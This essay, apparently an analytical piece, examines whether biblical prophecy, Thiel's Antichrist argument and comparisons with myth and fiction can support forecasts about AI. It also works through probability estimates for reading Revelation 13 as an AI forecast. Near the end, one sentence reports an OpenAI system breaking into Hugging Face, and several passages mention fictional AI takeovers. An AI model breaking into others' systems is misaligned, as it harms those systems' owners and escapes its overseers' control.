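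### Belief without public proof

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga thinks that Christians can know their faith is true without having evidence that would persuade anyone else. In *Rationality and public evidence* (2001), he describes a man suspected of a crime. The man had the means, motive and opportunity, he has committed such crimes before, and a credible witness claims to have seen him at the scene. The evidence everyone shares makes his guilt probable, but he knows he is innocent because he clearly remembers spending that afternoon on a solitary hike miles away.

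Plantinga proposes that Christian belief works in a similar way. On his model, which he takes from Thomas Aquinas and John Calvin, the Holy Spirit prompts people to believe, so they don't need an argument for their faith, just as the hiker doesn't need one for his memory. He claims that if Christianity is true, Christians probably know it, and that a critic who calls the belief irrational must therefore give reasons for thinking it false. The model does not show that Christianity is true, and he doesn't say it does.

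Even if Plantinga is right, his defence gives little support to a prediction about AI. The hiker knows from memory that he is innocent, but not who committed the crime. Plantinga defends belief in what he calls the great things of the gospel, and someone can be certain of those without knowing what John's speaking image stands for. A preacher might claim that the Holy Spirit revealed the image's meaning as well, but preachers who rely on the Spirit's guidance reach incompatible readings.

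The hiker also can't show a jury his memory. Similarly, a senator convinced by Revelation 13 that AI is dangerous would need other evidence to persuade colleagues who don't share that faith.

### Four premises

An argument from scripture to a prediction about AI needs all of these premises:

1. God, who knows the future, inspired the text.
2. The passage predicts events that have not happened yet.
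3. Those events involve AI.
4. The reader has correctly worked out what AI will do in them.

Suppose a churchgoer is 90% sure that God inspired Revelation, and has no doubt that chapter 13 is a prediction. She thinks there is a 10% chance that it concerns AI. If it does, she gives her pastor a 10% chance of having correctly worked out what AI will do. These figures are invented. The probability that all four premises hold is

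0.9 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009

or 0.9%. Any doubt about whether the chapter is a prediction would lower it further.

If she became completely certain that God inspired the book, the result would rise only to 1%. If her faith stayed at 90% but she raised both 10% figures to 50%, it would rise to 22.5%. An atheist will reject the first premise, but a devout Christian can find the argument just as unconvincing because its weakness is in the interpretation.

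The 0.9% is the probability that this route to the prediction succeeds, not the probability that AI will turn on people, which could happen whether or not John foresaw it. Suppose the pastor reads John as predicting that AI will turn on people, and that from her other evidence she estimates a 10% chance of this if the route fails. Her total probability is then 0.9% plus 10% of the remaining 99.1%, or about 10.8%.

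Alvin Plantinga broke the historical case for Christianity into six steps, gave each a probability of around 0.8 or 0.9, and multiplied them to get 0.35. In *Response to Plantinga’s Argument from “Dwindling Probabilities”*, the philosopher Richard Swinburne replied with the general point that a conclusion can be true even if one of the steps towards it is false, so its total probability must include the probabilities of the other routes to it.

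Swinburne also denied that a long argument has to be weak. If someone inspects 90 widgets out of 100 and finds them all red, it is reasonable to be 90% sure that all 100 are red. That conclusion depends on a guess about each of the ten remaining widgets, but each guess has a probability of more than 98%. An argument can also get stronger if each new claim brings new evidence. He advised critics to examine an argument's details instead of complaining about its length. For Revelation 13, that means asking whether the probability of each interpretive step is closer to 10% or to 98%.

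### What Revelation 13 may be about

Some Christians read Revelation 13 as a prediction of the end times, while others think John was writing about the Roman Empire. The number of the beast, 666, is a good clue for the Roman reading. Hebrew letters also serve as numerals, and "Neron Caesar", the Greek form of Nero's name, adds up to 666 when written in Hebrew. Some early manuscripts have 616 instead, which is the total for the Latin form, "Nero", without the final *n*. If John meant Nero, his first readers knew the beast as a persecutor of Christians.

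Early readers of Revelation would not have needed AI to make sense of its speaking image. The satirist Lucian describes a second-century prophet, Alexander of Abonoteichus, who exhibited a snake with an artificial head that gave oracles. An assistant outside the room supplied the voice through a tube made of cranes' windpipes. In the third century, Victorinus of Pettau, who wrote one of the oldest surviving commentaries on Revelation, expected a golden statue in the temple at Jerusalem, with a fallen angel speaking from inside it.

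Readers who are sure that the Bible foretells superhuman AI disagree about whether it will be hostile. Lincoln Cannon, president of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, told The Daily Dot that some believers connect Revelation 13 and a passage about the Antichrist with the risk of an unfriendly superintelligence. Others see a friendly one in the prophecies of Christ's return and of humans becoming like God. If readers can arrive at either interpretation without examining any AI system, they can't use the Bible to predict which kind to expect.

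The last premise is also problematic. Greg Laurie expects a human Antichrist with a speaking image, while Jordan Jueckstock takes AI to be the beast itself. John Lennox allows for both dangers in his book *God, AI and the End of History*. Muehlenberg (2025), in *Lennox On AI and the End of All Things*, quotes him as warning that the world will end up worshipping an intelligent machine and "being enslaved by it". A few pages later he writes that a single human despot will control the world.

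A despot could use such a machine, so Lennox isn't contradicting himself, but the two dangers call for different precautions. Making AI perfectly obedient to its owner would protect people from a machine with aims of its own, but it would also give the despot a tool he could rely on. The investor Peter Thiel reads the Antichrist differently, as a reason to be wary of people who want to restrain technology.

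### Lennox and Tegmark

Lennox argues that scripture deserves the same hearing that people give scientists who write about AI. He usually makes the comparison with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* opens with a story about a group called the Omega Team, whose AI eventually takes over the world. The book then describes a range of possible futures, including one in which a totalitarian world government makes everyone wear a security bracelet.

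In a Mind Matters interview published in 2020, when his book *2084* came out, Lennox said he wanted to take Revelation's scenario "much more seriously than Tegmark's". Evangelicals Now's *AI 'scarily parallels Biblical prophecy'* (2025) reports that he wrote in The Times in 2025 that if we take scientists' warnings about AI seriously, we should also take seriously biblical predictions "that become more realistic by the day". In *God, AI and the End of History* he finds it odd and inconsistent that many people respect Tegmark's scenarios but relegate Revelation to fantasy films.

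This complaint is fair against anyone who believes Tegmark's story because he is a physicist. But Tegmark does not ask people to take his word for it. Lennox himself says in Mind Matters News' *John Lennox* (2020) that Tegmark lists many outcomes, from a benevolent dictator to a machine that gets rid of humanity, without saying which he prefers. A reader can ask whether each step in a scenario is plausible. Lennox does this in the same interview, where he accuses Tegmark of "a bit of hype" and questions how much science supports one of Tegmark's claims.

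Revelation 13 can be considered in the same way. It is a plausible picture of how a government might control people by controlling what they buy and sell, and a reader doesn't need religious belief to see that. But Lennox wants to give it more weight than Tegmark's scenarios because of its source, and that requires all four premises. He is careful about the later ones, and Muehlenberg reports that Lennox won't be dogmatic about what technology will be involved.

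Lennox also complains that people never ask how Revelation came to be so prescient. His evidence is modern surveillance, such as China's social credit system and the 200,000 cameras that Moscow put up in 2021, which he says can recognise people in hats or masks. These examples are evidence of John's foresight only if such a close match would be unlikely without it. Roman emperors already accepted worship, and rulers have long punished people by keeping them out of markets, so a general description of tyranny written in the year 95 was likely to fit some later government.

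Lennox remarks in *2084* that people with less hands-on experience of AI produce more unjustified speculation about it. Reasons to Believe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by a Christian who has spent his career in AI research, agrees and applies the remark to people who expect AI to replace God, though it applies equally to people who expect AI to be the beast of Revelation.

### Jewish and Muslim readings

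Jews and Muslims have found modern technology in their own texts. The Zohar, the central work of Jewish mysticism, foretells that the gates of wisdom above and the springs of wisdom below will open in the 600th year of the sixth millennium of the Jewish calendar (1839–40). Writers in the Hasidic movement Chabad interpret the springs below as modern science and technology, which they say prepare the world for the age of the Messiah. This interpretation could easily include AI.

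Unlike Revelation 13, this prediction includes a date, and science advanced very quickly in the nineteenth century. But the Industrial Revolution had begun decades earlier, and a reader could have claimed a match for almost any year between 1700 and 1950. The passage also doesn't indicate whether the new wisdom will obey the people who build it.

A saying that Muslims attribute to Muhammad, in al-Tirmidhi's collection, is more specific. According to it, the last hour will not come until wild animals talk to people, a man's whip and sandal strap speak to him, and his thigh tells him what his family did while he was away. Some modern Muslims see the talking thigh as a prediction of the phone in a trouser pocket. The match is striking, but a fair assessment also has to count the talking animals. Other Muslims connect AI with the Dajjal, a one-eyed deceiver who resembles the Christian Antichrist.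 They face the same four questions as Lennox.

### What machines can be

Some people argue on religious grounds that machines will never be able to think. This is a claim about what is possible, so it needs a different kind of support than a prophecy does. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called this argument the theological objection. It holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to men and women but not to animals or machines.

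Turing accepted none of this but answered in theological terms. He thought the objection placed a serious limit on God's power. He argued that God could give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit, perhaps along with a mutation that gave it a suitable brain, and could do the same for a machine. In Turing's view, people who built such a machine would not be usurping God's power to create souls any more than parents do when they have children. Both would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

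If Turing's reply works, it shows only that the objection fails to prove thinking machines impossible. It does not show that God would give a machine a soul, and Turing himself called the reply mere speculation. The objection still has defenders, such as the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord, whose *God, souls, and Turing* (2010) describes the reply as a rapid and only "purported" refutation.

Turing's more general reason for being unimpressed by theological arguments was their poor record. In Galileo's time, people argued that two biblical verses refuted Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun. In one, the sun stands still for Joshua, and in the other, God lays the foundations of the earth so that it should never move. Turing wrote that this argument looks futile now but made a quite different impression before people had the knowledge to answer it.

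The theologian Augustine warned against this mistake more than a thousand years before Galileo. In *The Literal Meaning of Genesis*, he told Christians not to commit themselves so firmly to one reading of an obscure passage that they would fall with it if it proved wrong. He also worried that a non-Christian who knows about the stars and hears a Christian talk nonsense about them, supposedly from scripture, would not believe the same books about the resurrection.

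In his 1615 letter to the Grand Duchess Christina of Tuscany, which quotes Augustine at length, Galileo argued that inquiries into nature should begin with observation and proof, not with passages of scripture. He repeated a cardinal's remark that the Holy Spirit teaches us how to go to heaven, not how the heavens go. But he also wrote that if an unproved claim conflicted with the Bible, people should hold it to be false.

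Got Questions breaks Augustine's rule when it concludes that science, observation and scripture all refute the possibility of a fully conscious AI or a runaway superintelligence. The site cites a passage in Isaiah in which God's thoughts are higher than human thoughts. It infers that because people cannot outdo their creator, machines cannot outdo theirs. But the passage compares God with people and gives no general principle about makers and what they make. Wiener's example of a draughts program that beat its author shows that no such principle holds for particular skills.

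Got Questions also appeals to a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, which it takes to mean that a system can never become more capable than its originator. The theorem is about limits on what formal mathematical systems can prove. Turing had already considered a better version of this argument, which says that such limits apply to machines but not to people. He replied that nobody had proved that the human mind is free of them.

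Rabbis have long discussed the religious status of golems, artificial men brought to life by holy words. Zvi Ashkenazi, who died in 1718, ruled that a golem could not count towards the ten men needed for public prayer. His ruling did not address what a golem would be able to do. People who worry about AI can accept a similar ruling about machines, because a machine could break into a company's servers whether or not it had a soul.

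### Warnings that are not forecasts

Much religious writing about AI does not claim to know the future. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note on artificial and human intelligence published in January 2025, compares AI with the idols in the Psalms, which have mouths but cannot speak. It says AI may be more seductive because it can speak, or at least seems to, citing the verse in Revelation 13 about the speaking image. The note uses this verse to warn people against worshipping something they have made. That warning would be equally sound if John was writing only about Nero.

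In discussing weapons that choose their own targets, the note raises the possibility of a threat to humanity's survival. It attributes this concern to AI researchers and does not cite prophecy.

Pope Leo XIV signed an encyclical about AI on 15 May 2026, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) reports his warning that the race to build AI could become a new Tower of Babel. In Genesis, people build a tower to reach heaven, and God stops them by confusing their language. Leo fears a dazzling achievement that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points.

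He uses the Genesis story to explain what would be wrong with AI concentrating power. He doesn't claim that Genesis predicts AI companies. Whether AI will concentrate power depends on money, computers and laws, so anyone who doubts it will want evidence about those.

Warnings and forecasts are not always easy to separate. Life, Hope & Truth, a Christian website, also uses Babel as a warning that human power outruns human wisdom. It takes its estimate of the danger from Toby Ord, who ranks AI as the greatest risk to human survival. But it then quotes Jesus's promise in Matthew 24 that God will cut short a time of destruction that would otherwise leave nobody alive. That promise is a forecast, and someone who relied on it would rule out human extinction from AI and have less reason to spend money on preventing it. It needs the same scrutiny as the prediction of a killing image, even though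 it is more comforting.

### When the date passes

Some interpreters of prophecy have made predictions precise enough to check. William Miller, a Baptist preacher in New York State, worked from a verse in Daniel that gives 2,300 days until the cleansing of a sanctuary. He counted each day as a year, started from a Persian king's decree in 457 BC, and concluded that Christ would return in about 1843. When that prediction failed, Miller's followers settled on 22 October 1844. Some later decided that the date had been right but the event had happened in heaven, and went on to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church.

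The radio preacher Harold Camping announced that Judgement Day would be 21 May 2011. After that date passed, he said that a spiritual judgement had taken place and that the world would end on 21 October. The following year he admitted that he had been wrong and called his prediction sinful.

Prophets have long defended failed predictions by reinterpreting them. Hume mentions that the prophet Alexander of Abonoteichus persuaded the emperor Marcus Aurelius to rely on his prophecies for a military expedition. According to Lucian, the Romans were badly defeated, and Alexander replied that the god had promised a victory without specifying which side would win.

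A list of past predictions of the end of the world will contain only failures, even if the end is near, because nobody would be left to record a prediction that came true in the way its supporters expected. This record therefore doesn't show that the world will never end. The failures do count against the methods that produced them, such as the arithmetic Miller used to predict the end in 1844. Predictions about who the Antichrist is don't have the problem of leaving no witnesses, since plenty of people would have been around to notice if one of them, such as the claim about Franklin Roosevelt, had been right.

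The Bible gives its own test of prophecy in Deuteronomy 18:22, which says that a message spoken in God's name did not come from God if the predicted event does not happen. A correct prediction is not enough, because Deuteronomy 13 tells people to reject a prophet whose sign comes true if he then leads them to other gods. The test is harder to apply to Jonah, who announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, after which the people repent and God spares the city. A prophecy that fails may therefore have been a conditional warning that people heeded.

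In Matthew 24:36, Jesus contradicts people like Miller more directly, saying that only the Father knows the day or the hour. According to Qur'an 7:187, too, only God knows the hour. A rabbi in the Talmud curses people who calculate the end, because when their date passes, others will conclude that the Messiah is never coming.

Believers can reasonably blame Miller rather than Daniel for the mistake, since Miller's method of counting may have been wrong even if God inspired the book. But they should treat successes the same way. If they blame the interpreter for every failure and credit the text for every success, no result could count against the text.

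Laurie and Lennox follow the advice in Matthew and give no date for the events they connect with AI. This saves them from Camping's embarrassment, but the test in Deuteronomy also can't show that they are wrong. To make the reading testable, someone could state in advance which technology is the mark, in which country people will need it to buy food, and by what year.

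## Thiel's argument from the Antichrist

Peter Thiel doesn't name the Antichrist or set a date for him either, but he draws a more practical conclusion from prophecy than Laurie or Lennox do. He thinks people who want worldwide control of AI may help a tyrant take over the world. This is a prediction about how people will respond to AI, not about how AI will behave, so no test of a model can show whether he is right.

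Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and was the first outside investor in Facebook. He set out the idea in a filmed interview, the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, in October 2024. In September 2025 he began a series of four private lectures in San Francisco. Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025) describes them as off the record, but recordings leaked. In November 2025 the conservative religious magazine First Things published *Voyages to the End of the World*, an essay he wrote with Sam Wolfe.

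Thiel took the lectures to Rome in March 2026. *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) reports that Italian politicians called his ideas scandalous. The National Catholic Reporter notes that Catholic universities first associated with the event later denied any official involvement. That July, Thiel and Wolfe published a second essay in First Things, *The Pope and the Antichrist*.

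### The argument in steps

Thiel prefers hints and allusions to numbered premises, but his argument comes to roughly this:

1. The Bible foretells a final tyrant who will rule the whole world and promise "peace and safety".
2. People would normally refuse a world government, but they may accept one if they are frightened enough of a catastrophe.
3. Warnings about AI add to that fear, and only a government able to watch everybody could stop dangerous AI everywhere.

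So people who call for worldwide control of AI are helping to clear the tyrant's way, whatever they intend.

In the Hoover Institution interview, Thiel calls the second step his "speculative thesis". He imagines a state that has to monitor every keystroke to stop anyone from programming a forbidden AI. He accepts that some new technologies are dangerous, but he thinks doing without them would be more dangerous, because people in a society without growth would fight over a fixed amount of wealth.

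Thiel was blunter in his San Francisco lectures. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* quotes him as saying that the Antichrist of this century is a Luddite who wants to stop all science. He called Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg the Antichrist's "legionnaires". The two essays barely discuss AI, so the third step depends mostly on the interview and the lectures.

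Thiel also argues that we should worry much more about the Antichrist than about Armageddon, the final catastrophe, because nobody worries about the Antichrist. But people neglect some dangers because they are improbable. Neglect may be a good reason to study a real danger, but it doesn't make the danger more likely.

### What scripture supports

The phrase "peace and safety" comes from 1 Thessalonians 5:3, where Paul writes that sudden destruction will come while people are saying those words. He doesn't mention a ruler who promises peace and safety. The people in the verse sound complacent, so the verse fits someone who says AI is nothing to worry about at least as well as it fits someone who warns that AI may kill us all.

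Thiel and Wolfe present the choice as "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and say that a Christian should answer "neither" and pray for new miracles and new technologies. In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the theologian Douglas Farrow (2026) calls this a false dilemma that Paul and John would not have recognised. He thinks they would have answered "both", because the Antichrist brings about Armageddon and also meets his fate there. Thiel partly concedes this in the interview, saying that in the biblical accounts the Antichrist comes first and the world reaches Armageddon anyway.

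Farrow also denies that technology can summon the Antichrist or hold him back. As with Revelation 13, a devout Christian can reject the interpretation.

### What the stories contribute

Thiel says he found the second step by noticing a plot hole in two stories. In Vladimir Solovyov's 1900 tale of the Antichrist and Robert Hugh Benson's novel *Lord of the World*, a charming man becomes ruler of the world, but neither author explains convincingly how. The Antichrist gives hypnotic speeches and people submit. Thiel thinks we have been able to explain his rise since 1945, because such a man could win power by constantly talking about Armageddon.

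The added detail improves the story, but like the invasion of Poland that the analysts considered, it makes the plot more convincing without making it more probable.

*Voyages* discusses four more works. In Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), scientists on a hidden island have flying machines, submarines and weapons stronger than any in Europe, which suggests how one state might conquer the planet. In Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*, a king on a flying island punishes rebels below by blocking out the sun. The comic *Watchmen* (1986–87) illustrates the second step. The billionaire Adrian Veidt drops a fake alien on New York, killing millions, and the frightened Americans and Soviets set up a world government. The Japanese comic *One Piece* shows what such a government might become after 800 years, with a secret sovereign who suppresses old technology and hunts down rebels.

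None of this is evidence about how people respond to fear. The four works give Thiel's argument some memorable images, but all three of its steps would remain without them.

The history of nuclear weapons can support Thiel's argument better, because it records how real people responded to a real danger. Thiel and Wolfe cite the demand for worldwide control of atomic energy in the 1946 film *One World or None?*. They also quote the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who agreed that there could be no permanent peace without world government. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy spoke of an international system that could settle disputes and make it possible to abolish arms.

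So fear of annihilation did lead serious people to propose something like a world government, but they didn't get one. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused. Two months after Kennedy's speech, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Later agreements added inspectors, but the main nuclear powers kept their bombs. This history counts against the second step, because people in those years were as frightened of destruction as they have ever been and still didn't form a world government. Thiel and Wolfe acknowledge that the Cold War put the "one world" project out of sight, but they don't consider this objection.

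The history in Thiel's argument includes Wendell Willkie's *One World*, a plea for world government that was a bestseller in 1943, two years before the public had heard of an atomic bomb. This is another difficulty for the argument, because some of the demand for world government came from an ordinary wish to end wars.

Thiel could reply that eighty years is not long and that a world government would need to succeed only once. Both points are true, but the nuclear case is then evidence only that the outcome is possible, and he needs evidence that it is likely.

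### Ten suspects

People have long tried to identify the Antichrist. According to *Voyages*, popular suspects have included the emperors Nero and Domitian, Muhammad, the Holy Roman Emperor Frederick II, various popes, Peter the Great, Napoleon, Hitler and Franklin Roosevelt. RealClearReligion's *The Antichrist Goes Mainstream* (2026) adds Barack Obama, Donald Trump, and a theory that the singer Taylor Swift and the footballer Travis Kelce would produce the Antichrist together.

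That makes ten people, leaving aside the popes and the hypothetical child. Eight are dead, and none of them ruled the world. Even if the prophecy were true, only one person could be the final tyrant, so at least nine of the ten accusations must be false. The full list of suspects over two thousand years is far longer, so anyone who hears a new name and knows nothing else should give it much less than a 10% chance of being right.

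Thiel answers that the Antichrist can be a type, a system or an individual, and he accuses no particular person. On this view, Nero and Napoleon were forerunners of the Antichrist. The idea of forerunners is old in Christian theology, since the first letter of John says that there are already many antichrists.

But the list is also a problem for anyone who accuses a movement. *Voyages* says pamphleteers used the Antichrist to attack their enemies, and the second essay in First Things claims that everyone who thinks about the subject long enough settles on a candidate. If so, Thiel would have found one among his opponents whether or not any Antichrist was coming.

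That essay spends much of its length trying to identify whom Pope Benedict XVI might have suspected of being the Antichrist, though he never named anyone. Thiel and Wolfe choose Hans Küng, a theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic for the sake of peace. They have decent evidence that Benedict disliked the project, as he once referred readers to a friend's attack on it. They also emphasize that the Antichrist in Solovyov's tale has an honorary doctorate from the University of Tübingen. Benedict mentioned this detail more than once, and Küng taught at Tübingen for 36 years. But Benedict had taught there as well, so the detail also fits him.

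### Reading Imu backwards

*One Piece* provides a shorter example of how much freedom this kind of reading allows. Its secret sovereign is called Nerona Imu. Thiel and Wolfe connect "Nerona" with Nero and read "Imu" backwards as *umi*, Japanese for "sea". Together the names make "Nero the sea", which suggests the beast that rises from the sea in Revelation 13.

They read one name forwards and the other backwards, without a rule for choosing the direction. Read forwards, *imu* is a Japanese verb that means to shun something as taboo. Reversing it to get *umi*, "sea", works only in the Roman alphabet. Japanese spells the name with two signs, *i* and *mu*, and swapping them gives *mui*, which can mean inaction. Written close together, the same two signs look like the character for Buddha. A determined reader could connect any of these four meanings with a sinister figure who poses as a god.

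Suppose each way of reading a name has a 5% chance of matching something in the Bible's passages about the Antichrist, and a reader is willing to try 20 ways. These figures are invented, and they treat the attempts as independent. The chance of at least one match is then

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. If the reader can choose among three characters, it rises to about 95%, and *One Piece* has run for more than 1,100 chapters.

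Thiel and Wolfe may still be right about what the author, Eiichiro Oda, intended. Imu looks like a black spike with eyes, a mouth and a crown, much like the "little horn" in Daniel, and the hero defeats a dragon after his hair turns white like Christ's in Revelation. Several such matches make a deliberate allusion quite plausible. But if Oda copied the Antichrist from the Bible, the resemblance can't confirm the prophecy.

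Thiel and Wolfe's reading of Bacon is shakier. They decide that Joabin, a merchant on the island, secretly runs it and is the Antichrist, partly because he is "Jewish and gay". Bacon says that Joabin is a Jew and circumcised. Thiel and Wolfe get the claim that he is gay by joking that the narrator learned about the circumcision in circumstances too scandalous to print. Farrow calls their decoding unreliable. He wonders whether they took the idea from Solovyov, whose Antichrist loses his Jewish followers when they discover that he is not circumcised.

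### What would count against it

Thiel also interprets numbers loosely. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘* quotes a lecture in which he argues that the Antichrist will be a youthful conqueror, since Christ and Alexander the Great both died at about 33. He adds that in a society run by old people, "66 is the new 33". Because his age criterion allows both 33 and 66, it excludes very few politicians.

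Thiel is equally flexible about countries. Paul mentions a force that holds the Antichrist back, which theologians call the *katechon*, from the Greek for "restrainer". A theologian writing for USC Dornsife notes that Paul never explains what it is. Reason reports that Thiel calls the United States the natural candidate for both the katechon and the Antichrist. His thesis therefore survives whether America refuses a treaty on AI, which would count as restraining the Antichrist, or leads the way to one, which would count as turning into him.

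Thiel's argument counts even silence about the Antichrist as evidence. He writes in *The Pope and the Antichrist* that nobody else is talking about the subject, and that Christians in most centuries would have taken this as a clear sign that the Antichrist was near. By that reasoning, public discussion of the Antichrist must be evidence that he is not near. RealClearReligion had already reported that the subject was all over the national press, largely because of Thiel.

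He could fix this by making a specific prediction, for example that by 2035 an international body will have the power to shut down computing centres in countries that object. If governments instead responded to fears about AI with competing national laws, he would have to be less confident in the thesis.

Joe Lonsdale, who founded Palantir with Thiel, defends him in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* by comparing ancient texts to a beginner's model of a complicated game. The first model will be partly wrong, but any guess is better than none, and the player improves it by playing. This is a good defence of using Daniel or Solovyov to think of a hypothesis. However, players improve their models because they sometimes lose, and Thiel hasn't said what would show that his model is wrong.

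Lonsdale also thinks Thiel deserves to be heard because of his record, and cites his early bets on Facebook, SpaceX and Donald Trump. These successes are evidence that Thiel is good at picking companies and candidates, which is a different skill from forecasting the political order of the whole world.

### Emergencies without the Antichrist

Thiel's worry does not depend on the Bible or the comics. People who fear a disaster let governments take powers they would normally refuse to grant, and governments keep some of those powers after the danger has passed. An atheist can accept this argument, and historians can test it. *Reason* magazine links the lectures to *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the historian Robert Higgs made a similar argument about the growth of American government, though Thiel does not explicitly cite him.

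Testing whether emergencies expand government power would require a list of emergencies drawn up before anyone checked what governments did in them. The list would have to include emergencies in which governments took no new powers, or took them and later gave them back. The test would also need a comparison with calmer periods, because governments grow in those too.

Even strong evidence that emergencies expand the US government would not show that they lead to a world government. An emergency that strengthens a national government also gives it more means to resist a global one, and the Second World War left the United States and the Soviet Union less able to share power. People also live through wars and depressions, whereas they are only warned about an AI catastrophe. Fear of nuclear war is a closer precedent, and it did not lead to a world government.

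It also matters how much power a proposal would give officials. The ambitious proposals Thiel describes are real. Peter Robinson, who interviewed him for Hoover, read out a passage in which Bostrom says that problems of international coordination call for effective global governance. But a law requiring companies to test their models before release gives officials far less power than a system that records every keystroke, and evidence about one is poor evidence about the other.

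A fair comparison also has to cover who gains power if nobody regulates AI. Ross Douthat of The New York Times suggested to Thiel that Palantir's surveillance technology could be a tool for the Antichrist. Farrow raises a similar concern without appealing to prophecy, doubting that a society can stay free if it combines deregulated technology with total surveillance by companies like Palantir.

### Thiel's interests

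The most common complaint about the argument is that it serves Thiel's interests. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, writes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. In Lichtenberg's view, Palantir depends on light oversight of surveillance. Thiel has also backed dozens of AI companies. Lichtenberg doesn't accuse Thiel of faking his beliefs, and notes that he has thought about these questions for a long time.

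Thiel's investments would give him a motive to oppose regulation whether or not it leads to tyranny, so his opposition is very weak evidence that it does. But the claim that emergencies concentrate power doesn't depend on his word, because historians can check it against what governments did after 1945. Rejecting the claim because of his investments would be the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim false because of where it came from.

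Lichtenberg's better objection is that the religious language closes the debate. If people who want to regulate AI are serving the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. The secular version of the argument allows that discussion. Someone who fears that governments will keep emergency powers can support a law on testing AI models and ask for it to expire after five years.

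## Whether resemblance to fiction or religion counts against a prediction

Thiel takes the Antichrist seriously and uses him to argue against people who fear AI. But other critics of those people bring up religion because they think a prediction that resembles a myth or a film is probably a fantasy. Since films and prophecies are poor evidence about AI, it may seem reasonable to count a resemblance to them against a prediction.

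### Prometheus and Religion 2.0

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, gave a popular version of this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay published by his firm, a16z. He argues that our culture has long taught us to fear our own inventions. In the Greek myth, Prometheus gave people fire and the gods condemned him to perpetual torture. Mary Shelley retold the myth in *Frankenstein*, and Andreessen complains that every newspaper story about AI panic now includes a picture of a red-eyed robot from the *Terminator* films. He thinks such myths make people react emotionally instead of reasoning, and that we needn't panic just because premodern people did.

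Andreessen acknowledges that this doesn't settle the matter, since a moral panic can be about a real danger and impugning people's motives isn't enough. On the merits, he argues that AI is mathematics and code, so it has no goals and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. This argument doesn't depend on the comparison to Prometheus, but it isn't very good, because a chess program isn't alive either and still picks moves that help it win.

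The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made the comparison with religion at greater length in a talk in Zagreb, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He called belief in superintelligent AI "Religion 2.0" because it lets atheists imagine building a God instead of believing in one. In his description, the AI is all-powerful and all-knowing, and believers must act now and need money. He also counted four ways the belief offers them immortality. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk to readers in June.

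Cegłowski began with arguments about AI itself. He said a brilliant AI on a server might not be able to get people to do what it wants, just as Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier. He also argued that intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation, since the best chip designers would need centuries to make a chip on a desert island. Events can count for or against such arguments. OpenAI's system broke into Hugging Face without having to persuade anybody, which counts against the first argument.

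### What Geraci claims

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies who has studied the history behind this comparison, uses the name "Apocalyptic AI" for a set of beliefs popularised by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Ray Kurzweil. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, describe it in four parts. Believers divide the world into mind and body, or software and hardware. They feel alienated because biological minds learn slowly and die. They expect a glorious new world of computation to overcome this alienation, and expect to enter that world by uploading their minds into machines.

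Geraci traces this structure to Jewish and Christian texts, including 4 Ezra and Revelation. The order of events is also similar. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before the earth is destroyed, and in Apocalyptic AI, technology makes the earth a paradise before machines replace biological life.

*Religion among Robots* (Geraci, 2024) suggests why people might have borrowed the structure. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge proposed that people invented gods because they wanted things no human could give them, such as immortality. If so, we can expect people who lose faith in the gods to look for those things elsewhere, and science is an obvious candidate. Geraci admits the theory may be wildly inaccurate, though he thinks it fits the present very well.

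He makes no claim about whether the promises are true, and writes that he neither supports nor rejects the old or new forms of salvation. He does doubt that human-level AI is close, because he thinks language models don't know anything. That reason is about the technology, so its strength doesn't depend on any resemblance to Revelation.

### Where an idea came from

Someone who concludes that a prediction about AI is false because people borrowed it from religion or myth commits the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail, an ancient mystical symbol. Chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves, regardless of where the idea came from.

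In a manifesto published by a16z in October 2023, Andreessen lists Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and Terminator as updated forms of the Prometheus myth. But J. Robert Oppenheimer was a real physicist who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Few inventions fit the myth better than the bomb, which destroyed two cities, so a danger's resemblance to the myth doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

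### Beliefs that people would hold anyway

The origin of a belief can still matter. If someone expects AI to rebel only because she grew up with films in which it does, she has no reason left once she realises this. Philosophers call an argument of this kind a *debunking argument*. Applied to the popular fear of AI, it has two premises:

1. People believe that AI will turn on its makers because the idea makes a gripping story or meets a religious need.
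2. The story would grip them, or they would feel the need, whether or not AI was going to do so.

If both are true, the fact that people believe it is no evidence that it will happen.

Andreessen gives some support to this argument when he says that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet all set off panics. If people panic about every important technology, they would panic about AI whether it was dangerous or harmless. The panic would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it wouldn't be evidence that AI is dangerous or that it is safe.

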